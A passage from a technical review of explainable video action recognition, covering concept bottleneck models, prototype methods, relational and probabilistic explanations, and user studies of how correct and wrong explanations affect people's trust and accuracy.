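Fifty people compared explanations of the same action prediction. They preferred TraCE to DANCE and to a bottleneck with motion concepts in words in at least 93% of responses, and to SALF-CBM, which combines concepts with heat maps, in about 78%. A 50-person study of video questions included only cases where both models gave the same correct answer. Participants preferred TraCE to concepts in words in 70.4% of comparisons and to poses in 85.6%.

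The participants in the first study also rated how well individual concepts matched the videos that activated them most. TraCE's concepts scored 4.2 out of 5, and 2.7 when the researchers secretly replaced each concept with a random one. DANCE's poses scored 2.5 with both the right concepts and random ones.

In the DANCE paper, however, Lee and colleagues had reported a score of 4.3 for their poses on almost the same question. The TraCE study used different videos, including some of object movements, where a whole body may not be visible. Such ratings depend on the choice of videos as well as the kind of concept. All these studies measure how convincing or helpful an explanation seems, not whether it is faithful.

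### Learned examples as concepts

HIPE, the system from *Hierarchical Explanations for Video Action Recognition*, also builds its decisions from parts that people can inspect, using the three levels of prototypes described earlier. During training, it repeatedly replaces each prototype with the closest matching patch from a training video of the right category. A viewer can then look at the patch itself without anyone having to name it.

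HIPE compares every patch of a new clip with each prototype and keeps the best match. If d is the distance between their features, the similarity is

log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε))

where ε is a small constant. With ε = 0.01, an exact match scores 4.6 and a patch at distance 1 scores 0.7. The similarities pass through another layer into a curved space in which related actions lie close together. HIPE chooses the action at the smallest distance, so a prototype's contribution is not simply its score times a weight.

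The levels can help when the viewer doesn't know the action. For "playing daf", the broader prototypes show that it involves percussion and a musical instrument. People have to define these categories, but they don't have to annotate individual videos. In the reported experiments, HIPE reduces the usual loss of accuracy on UCF101 and on ActivityNet, a set with 200 kinds of activity.

A prototype can still be hard to interpret. In one example, the prototype for "applying eye make-up" is an eye, and the one for the broader category of self-grooming shows hair, so the viewer has to work out what the hair stands for. If HIPE matched the bottle clip to a video of a hand pushing a cup, the match could be based on the hand, the table or the movement, and heat maps can be ambiguous in a similar way.

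### Correcting a decision by editing concepts

A user who sees a misleading concept can switch it off for one video or change its weight for all videos. Lee and colleagues switched off the scene concept "table tennis club" for a video of a cricket shot, which DANCE had labelled as table tennis mainly because of that concept. DANCE then labelled the video correctly.

They also changed weights in a version of UCF101 with altered backgrounds. DANCE had detected a suitable movement in videos of volleyball spiking, but the weight connecting it to the label was zero. Setting the weight to 1 corrected 98 errors and caused one new one. Similar changes to three classes in total raised accuracy from 77.7% to 82.0% without retraining.

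The second kind of result is more convincing. Anyone who already knows the right label can try concepts until removing one produces it, so a successful correction is weak evidence about other videos. A change to a weight affects every video, so its side effects can be measured. For the capped bottle, reducing the cap's weight for "opening bottle" from 2.5 to 2.2 would reverse the decision (2.06 against 2.10), but it would also make real openings harder to recognise. Anyone who makes such a change should test it on videos they did not use to choose it.

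### Scores that carry more than their names

The most serious objection to concept bottlenecks is information leakage, in which a concept's score contains information that its name does not describe. Suppose "table top" scores 0.50 when an object moves left and 0.52 when it moves right. With a weight of 50, this difference changes the class score by one point. The explanation would list the table top even though the model was using the direction of movement.

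The published results for TraCE suggest that leakage occurs, although Lee and colleagues do not interpret them this way. A model that could recognise each pair of opposite actions in Chiral SSv2, but not the direction, would be right about half the time if both classes were equally common. With object and scene concepts alone, TraCE was right 74.6% of the time. The encoder had already learned to classify Something-Something v2, the source of these videos, so its features probably contain the direction, and the object scores could easily reflect it. Some objects may also move more often in one direction, which would raise accuracy without leakage.

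The bottleneck is also not very narrow. For this dataset, TraCE computes 844 concept scores from 768 features. When there are at least as many scores as features, weighted sums can preserve all the information in the features, whatever the scores are named.

The classifier uses few concepts per label, which limits leakage because a large weight or a long list of small ones incurs a penalty. However, 25 scores can still carry a good deal of information that the concepts don't name, and accuracy drops sharply when the list is much shorter.

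Another approach is to make different kinds of concept rely on different features. When the researchers added training terms to encourage this, the number of their 50 most important features that motion and object concepts shared fell from 12 to 8, compared with about 3 expected by chance. Accuracy rose from 84.2% to 87.8%, so greater separation need not reduce accuracy. However, different features can carry the same information, so a smaller overlap doesn't rule out leakage.

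The researchers also found that reversing or rotating a video largely preserved the overall meaning of its strongest object and scene concepts, with a similarity between 0.81 and 0.98, where 1 means no change. This suggests that the concept names a reader sees are fairly stable, but the measure doesn't capture small changes in the scores, which the classifier could use. A more direct test would be to train a classifier to tell videos from their reversed versions using only the object and scene scores. Success would show that those scores contain information about time.

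### The encoder and the original model

Even without leakage, a bottleneck explains only the step from concepts to label, not why "bottle cap" scored 0.9. The encoder might respond to the cap, or to the way two fingers grip something small. For objects and scenes, the training labels are similarity scores from another model, so the concept layer also learns that model's mistakes.

TraCE's motion concepts can be judged by a clearer standard, because the direction of movement is a physical fact. The strongest one matched the true direction in 67.5% of videos, compared with 25% for guessing, but was still wrong in about a third of them. Camera movement is another possible source of error, because everything in the picture moves left when the camera turns right.

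It is also uncertain which object a motion score refers to. Lee and colleagues checked this by computing the paths in each test video and matching them to that video's ten strongest motion concepts. The matching paths started on 64.5% of the marked hands and 63.5% of the marked objects, compared with about 29% of each for ten random concepts. The right kind of movement was therefore present in those places, but the encoder's score may still have come from elsewhere, because the paths play no part in the decision.

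Finally, the explanation applies to the new model, not to the one it replaces. On Chiral SSv2, the model without concepts classified 86.6% of the videos correctly and TraCE 84.9%. With these accuracies, the two models could disagree on anywhere from 1.7% to 28.5% of the videos. Someone who wants to know why the original model made a mistake would first have to check that TraCE makes the same one, and even then the reasons could differ.

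The objection no longer applies if the concept model replaces the original model, as with the frame-scoring model of Price and Damen. Users then also have to accept the concept model's accuracy, which may be reasonable for a one-point loss in action recognition but not for MoTIF's results on Something-Something v2. If the original model has to stay in use, it can instead be explained with post-hoc methods, such as separate masks for appearance and motion or concepts discovered after training.

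## Relations between concepts, and what users make of them

A correct list of concepts can fit two opposite actions. Putting a cup down on a table and picking it up both involve a hand, a cup and a table. The concepts "hand holding cup" and "cup on table" also occur in both actions, but in the opposite order. Suppose each concept is present for half the clip and the model averages each concept's score over time. Both concepts then average 0.5 in both actions, so any weighted sum of the averages is also the same. A motion concept such as "cup moving down" would help, but it would also fit a cup falling off a shelf.

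### Conjunction or relation

Rabold, Deininger and colleagues (2019), in *Enriching Visual with Verbal Explanations for Relational Concepts*, make a similar argument about heat maps of still images. A map that highlights a green block and a blue block looks the same whether the classifier needs both blocks to be present (a conjunction) or needs the green one to be on top of the blue one (a relation). Highlighting also can't show that an eye matters because it is wide open, or that a person matters because he is not holding a weapon.

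LIME-Aleph tests for relations by moving parts of the picture. It uses LIME to choose a few important squares of a grid, and records their colours and relative positions. For each relation, it then swaps the two related squares and runs the classifier again. If the probability of the class is still at least 0.8, the altered picture counts as a positive example, and otherwise as a negative one. Aleph, a program that learns logical rules, then searches for a rule that covers the positive examples and excludes the negative ones.

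The researchers first trained a small network to recognise pictures with a green square to the left of a blue one. Aleph found exactly this rule from seven versions of one picture, three positive and four negative. The second concept was a tower with a blue base and a green and a cyan square above it, in either order. The rule for this concept only excluded cyan from the bottom and fitted 9 of the 11 examples. When the method considered one more square, the rule became "cyan above blue". Every tower meets this condition, but so do many pictures without a tower, and Rabold and colleagues describe both rules as too general.

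The method is strong because its evidence comes from the classifier's response to the swap. The video equivalent would be to swap two events. A swap leaves no visible seam in these artificial pictures, but exchanging the two halves of a clip creates a sudden jump. For the cup, playing the whole clip backwards would avoid most of this problem.

### Relations in the scene and in the model

A relation in the scene connects things that the clip shows. It can be spatial (the cup is on the table), temporal (the holding ends before the hand withdraws) or between part and whole (the handle belongs to the cup). A relation in the model connects the model's own concepts, so that activating one strengthens or weakens another. A wheel is part of a truck whether or not the model's "truck" concept draws on its "wheel" concept. A model can also connect things that have no such connection in the scene. Lee,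 Mikriukov and colleagues (2024), in *Concept-Based Explanations in Computer Vision*, give the example of a model that represents "apron" and "female" as similar. (This is not the team behind TraCE.)

Relations in the scene and relations in the model need different evidence. For a relation in the scene, a researcher has to check that it holds in the clip and that the decision changes when the relation changes but the objects stay the same. For a relation in the model, a researcher has to change the activation of one concept while keeping the clip fixed, and measure the other concept. A correlation between the two activations is not enough. "Hand" and "cup" may rise and fall together only because hands usually hold cups in the training videos.

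The same review found in 2024 that researchers had done little work on which relations vision models represent, and very little on concepts in video.

### Explaining through parts and context

An And-Or graph describes the ways in which a scene can be put together. An And node divides something into its parts, such as a person into head, torso and arms. An Or node lists alternatives, such as sitting and standing. Choosing among the alternatives for one particular video gives a parse graph. Akula, Todorovic and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Language Interaction with Explainable AI Models*, answer a user's questions by reading this graph in different directions:

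| Question | Where the evidence is | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Why is the person sitting? | the same node | sitting has the highest detection score |
| Why is this a person? | the parts below | the head, torso and arms are visible |
| Why is there a chair? | the node above | a person is sitting |

In the last case the chair is hidden, so there is no detection score to report. The system can also relate scenes over time. In one example, people enter an auditorium in the first scene and run out of it in the second. If the user objects that nobody is entering in the first scene, the system replies that, in that case, nobody should be coming out in the second.

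The researchers asked 55 students to choose the correct explanation for each question about action videos. For simple "why" questions, they expected most students to choose the detection score, but only 23% did, while 46% chose the explanation from context. The results for several other question types are hard to use because the text describes most students as preferring common-sense explanations, but the table lists those percentages under counterfactual ones.

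The choices show what people accept as an answer to a question, but not that the system's conclusion depended on the context, since Akula and colleagues took the parse graphs as given. Explanations from context can also become circular. The paper suggests using chairs that were visible earlier to explain the conclusion that people are sitting, and using a sitting person to explain the conclusion that there is a chair. If the earlier chairs were a detection error, each claim would appear to confirm the other.

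### A probabilistic model over activity labels

Roy, Nourani and colleagues (2023), in *Explainable Activity Recognition in Videos using Deep Learning and Tractable Probabilistic Models*, give relations a direct role in the decision. Their system has two layers. In the first, an image network called GoogLeNet assigns labels for actions, objects and locations to each frame. The second treats these labels as the readings of an unreliable sensor and estimates the true ones. Writing xₜ for the network's labels in frame t and yₜ for the true labels, it calculates

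P(y₁, …, yₙ | x₁, …, xₙ) = P(y₁ | x₁) · P(y₂ | x₂, y₁) · … · P(yₙ | xₙ, yₙ₋₁)

Each factor relates the labels in a frame to one another, and all but the first also relate them to the frame before.

Suppose the person was cutting a carrot in the previous frame, and the object stays the same from one frame to the next 95% of the time. The network now reports an orange, which it does for 80% of real oranges and 10% of carrots. The carrot gets 0.95 × 0.10 = 0.095 and the orange 0.05 × 0.80 = 0.040. The probability of a carrot is therefore 0.095/0.135, or about 70%, and the second layer overrules the network. (These numbers are invented, and the real system learns the combined probabilities from data for all labels together.)

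Each factor is a cutset network, a tree that branches on the values of some labels and ends in simple networks in which each remaining label depends directly on at most one other. For a single frame, an exact answer takes time proportional to the size of the structure, which is why the title calls such models tractable. For a whole video, exact calculation is generally not feasible, so the system follows 100 random samples from frame to frame. It uses only the current and earlier frames, so later evidence can't correct an earlier mistake.

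Users ask whether an activity took place. In the paper's smallest example, the most probable activity is cutting a carrot in frames 1 to 3 and eating it in frames 4 and 5. For the query "eat, carrot", the system answers yes and shows the second segment. It also lists cutting a carrot as the next most likely activity and gives a probability for each label (1.0 for "eat", 0.8 for "carrot" and 0.2 for "cut").

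The system can also give evidence for a "no" answer. If someone asks whether the person took a knife out of the drawer and no segment matches, the system shows the closest ones, such as taking a peeler out of the drawer or a knife out of the cupboard. This is more evidence than a heat map can give that something is absent. But if the network missed the knife, the user would get the same answer with the same kind of evidence.

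Roy and colleagues measured accuracy with the Jaccard index, which is the number of labels that are both predicted and true, divided by the number that are predicted or true.

| Test videos | Network alone | With relations within a frame | With relations over time as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking (3 videos) | 0.861 | 0.856 | 0.867 |
| Laboratory work (1 video) | 0.630 | 0.756 | 0.831 |

The gain is large for laboratory work, where many objects are similar tubes and bottles, but it was measured on a single test video. For cooking, relations within a frame slightly lowered the score. The paper's second measure, the share of wrong labels, is 0.116 for the full system on the cooking videos. With 28 labels, this would mean more than three errors per frame, which is hard to reconcile with a Jaccard index of 0.867 if a frame has about three true labels.

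GoogLeNet takes one frame at a time, so smoothing its labels over neighbouring frames might produce part of the improvement. A comparison with this smoothing would show how much the relations between different labels add.

The second layer computes the answer, so its probabilities are a built-in explanation of that step, though not of why the network reported an orange. The relations are also statistical, unlike the fixed transition rules of Zhuo and colleagues. If knives nearly always lie on cutting boards in the training videos, the system may add "cutting board" to a frame in which the knife lies on a plate. The explanation would then present a pattern from the training videos as something in the clip.

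### Links between concepts inside a model

Kowal, Wildes and Derpanis (2024), in *Visual Concept Connectome (VCC)*, measure relations in the model. They turn a trained image classifier into a graph whose nodes are concepts, arranged by layer, and whose links show how much an earlier concept contributes to a later one. The method has three steps:

1. **Divide the images.** Starting at the deepest layer and working back, group positions with similar features into segments, and divide each segment further in the layer before.
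2. **Find the concepts.** Cluster the segments of each layer separately. The centre of a cluster represents a concept.
3. **Measure the links.** Find the direction of the earlier concept as TCAV does, and calculate whether a small step in that direction brings the later layer closer to the later concept.

For the third step, let a be the activations in the earlier layer, g(a) the activations they produce in the later one, q the centre of the later concept, and v the direction of the earlier concept. The quantity to calculate is

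∇‖g(a) − q‖ · v

where the gradient is taken with respect to a. This is the same kind of derivative as in TCAV, but here a negative value means that the earlier concept contributes to the later one, because the distance shrinks.

In a graph for the class "tow truck", concepts for wheels and for asphalt both feed a later concept that the researchers call "wheel on the road". Near the output, one concept covers tow trucks and another covers backgrounds such as road and trees, and both strongly influence the label. The name "wheel on the road" implies a spatial relation, but the links show only that wheels and asphalt both contribute. Testing whether the wheel has to be *on* the asphalt would require swapping the two, as LIME-Aleph does.

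A gradient also describes only very small changes. Suppressing the wheel concept and measuring how much the later concept weakens would give stronger evidence for the link.

The published experiments concern image classification. Kowal's 2025 thesis still describes links between layers as a method for image models and treats concepts in video separately, and none of the video studies discussed here uses a connectome. Tubes could replace image segments, but the method averages a segment's features over all its positions. Averaging a tube's features over time as well could lose the order of events, which distinguishes putting something down from picking it up.

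### Letting video concepts interact

Recent concept models for video differ in whether concepts can influence one another. MoTIF, by Knab and colleagues, prevents this by giving each concept its own channel. *Drop the Details, Get the Gist* (Yoshiyama, Wang and Nakashima, 2026) presents a model that allows it. The model scores overlapping six-second segments for thousands of text concepts, then passes the sequence of scores to a transformer, which can combine any concepts from any segments. It recognised 89.5% of recipes in a set of cooking videos and 93.5% of household activities, compared with 90.7% and 94.3% for models without concepts.

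The price is that the contributions no longer add up to the label's total. Yoshiyama and colleagues instead set one concept's scores to zero throughout the video and record how far the probability of the correct label falls. They acknowledge that this doesn't separate interactions between concepts. An invented case with two concepts, A and B, shows the difficulty:

| How the model uses A and B | Both | Only A | Only B | Neither | Fall when one is masked | Interaction |
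|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| needs both | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| needs either | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | −0.8 |
| adds them up | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0 |

The interaction in the last column is

p(both) − p(only A) − p(only B) + p(neither)

When either of two concepts is enough for the model's decision, masking one at a time makes both look irrelevant, as with near-duplicate frames. Measuring the interaction between the two solves this for a given pair, but one of the concept sets has 8,973 entries, which form about 40 million pairs. Researchers would need a way to choose which pairs to test.

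A positive interaction still shows only that the concepts matter in combination, not that their order matters. To test for an effect of order, a researcher could swap the concept scores of two segments and run the transformer again. This would be a temporal version of the swap in LIME-Aleph, and it would create no unnatural frames, because the transformer receives only scores.

### When the explanations are wrong

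Nourani, Roy and colleagues (2020), in *Don't Explain without Verifying Veracity*, tested how people work with a version of the cooking system. They recruited 160 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and assigned 40 to each of four groups. All participants answered the same 20 yes-or-no questions about four videos, which they could watch freely:

- The first group had no help.
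- The second received the system's answers.
- The third received the answers with the system's explanations, which were the relevant segments, the label scores and the most likely activities.
- The fourth received the same answers with explanations that belonged to other questions.

The researchers chose 20 questions, 16 of which the system answered correctly, and showed participants the correct answer after each response. The table compares the third and fourth groups with the second, which received only answers. All six differences are statistically significant.

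| Measure | Correct explanations | Wrong explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Errors | fewer | more |
| Time | less | less |
| Agreement with the system | more | less |

The system's answers alone did not significantly improve people's results compared with working without help. People given wrong explanations made more errors than those who had no help.

Nourani and colleagues interpret the lower agreement as a loss of trust. The answers were as accurate as in the other groups, but participants rejected more of them, and did so quickly. This is the opposite of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. The researchers also consider that poor explanations may have made people rush.

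The marked segments suggest another explanation. Users who check only the marked part of a video will finish early. If the marks belong to a different question, these users will often miss the activity and answer "no". Errors would then rise, and time and agreement would fall, even if trust in the system did not change.

Participants then predicted the system's answers to 20 new questions. The three groups that had worked with the system did about equally well, and their estimates of its accuracy did not differ significantly. Correct explanations therefore helped people answer the question they were working on, but there is no evidence that participants learned when the system tends to fail. Nourani and colleagues think this is probably because participants had too few chances to see its errors.

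### Catching the system's errors

Roy and colleagues report a comparison of 38 people with explanations and 40 with answers alone. The group sizes and the task match two groups of the 2020 study after exclusions, so this is probably a new analysis of the same data rather than a replication. It adds a breakdown by whether the system was right, which can be converted into these percentages:

| Measure | With explanations | Answers alone |
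|---|---|---|
| All errors | 9.7% | 13.1% |
| Participant right when the system was right | 93% | 88% |
| Participant right when the system was wrong | 78% | 81% |

Explanations helped people only on questions that the system had answered correctly. When the system was wrong, people with explanations did slightly worse, though the difference was not significant and each person saw only four such questions. These figures don't support the suggestion by Nourani and colleagues that good explanations allowed participants to identify the system's errors.

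The gain in speed was much larger than the gain in accuracy. The paper gives average times of 517 and 986 seconds "per trial", which must be totals for all 20 questions because whole sessions lasted 25 to 55 minutes. That is about 26 seconds per question with explanations and 49 without. Much of the difference may come from the marked segments, which let people jump to the right moment. This is useful, but a good video search would do the same without explaining the model.

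### First impressions

The order in which people see a system's successes and failures also matters. Nourani and colleagues mention their earlier video analysis study, in which it affected performance and people's understanding of the system more than explanations did. They followed it with *Anchoring Bias Affects Mental Model Formation and User Reliance in Explainable AI Systems*, a 2021 paper cited in *The Power of Perception in Human-AI Interaction* (2024). Anchoring is the tendency to keep a first impression. According to the survey *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), people who saw the system's strengths early were more prone to automation bias and made significantly more errors.

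A demonstration that starts with a system's best examples could therefore make people less careful later. The 2020 study reduced this problem by randomising the order of the videos and of the questions about each one. A study that shows everyone the same sequence can't separate the effect of an explanation from that of the first few examples.

### What preference ratings measure

Participants in the 2020 study rated the wrong explanations as less useful than the correct ones, so ratings contain some information. But people could see that these explanations were wrong. For example, a question about a carrot might come with a segment in which someone washes a knife. The study did not test explanations that look reasonable but are unfaithful, such as a heat map on the hand when the model relied on the table. Nothing in the clip would show the user that such an explanation is wrong.

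Other research suggests that trust would be higher in that case. The same survey of human-centred design describes studies in which the presence of an explanation increased trust, whatever its content. It also cites a study in which explanations made data scientists overconfident that a model was ready for use.

Lee and colleagues report high ratings for TraCE's motion concepts. Such ratings show that people can recognise the concepts in the videos, but not that the model used them. The comparisons in the TraCE study of video questions include only correct predictions, so they can't show whether an explanation helps anyone notice a mistake.

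A more informative study would use a model with a known shortcut, such as answering "putting down" whenever a table is visible. One group would receive explanations that show the table's role, and another would receive equally convincing ones that highlight the hand and the cup. Both groups would then predict the model's answers to new clips, including some of a person picking up a cup from a table. If the first group predicted more of the model's mistakes, the faithful explanations would have taught people something about the model, regardless of which kind they preferred.
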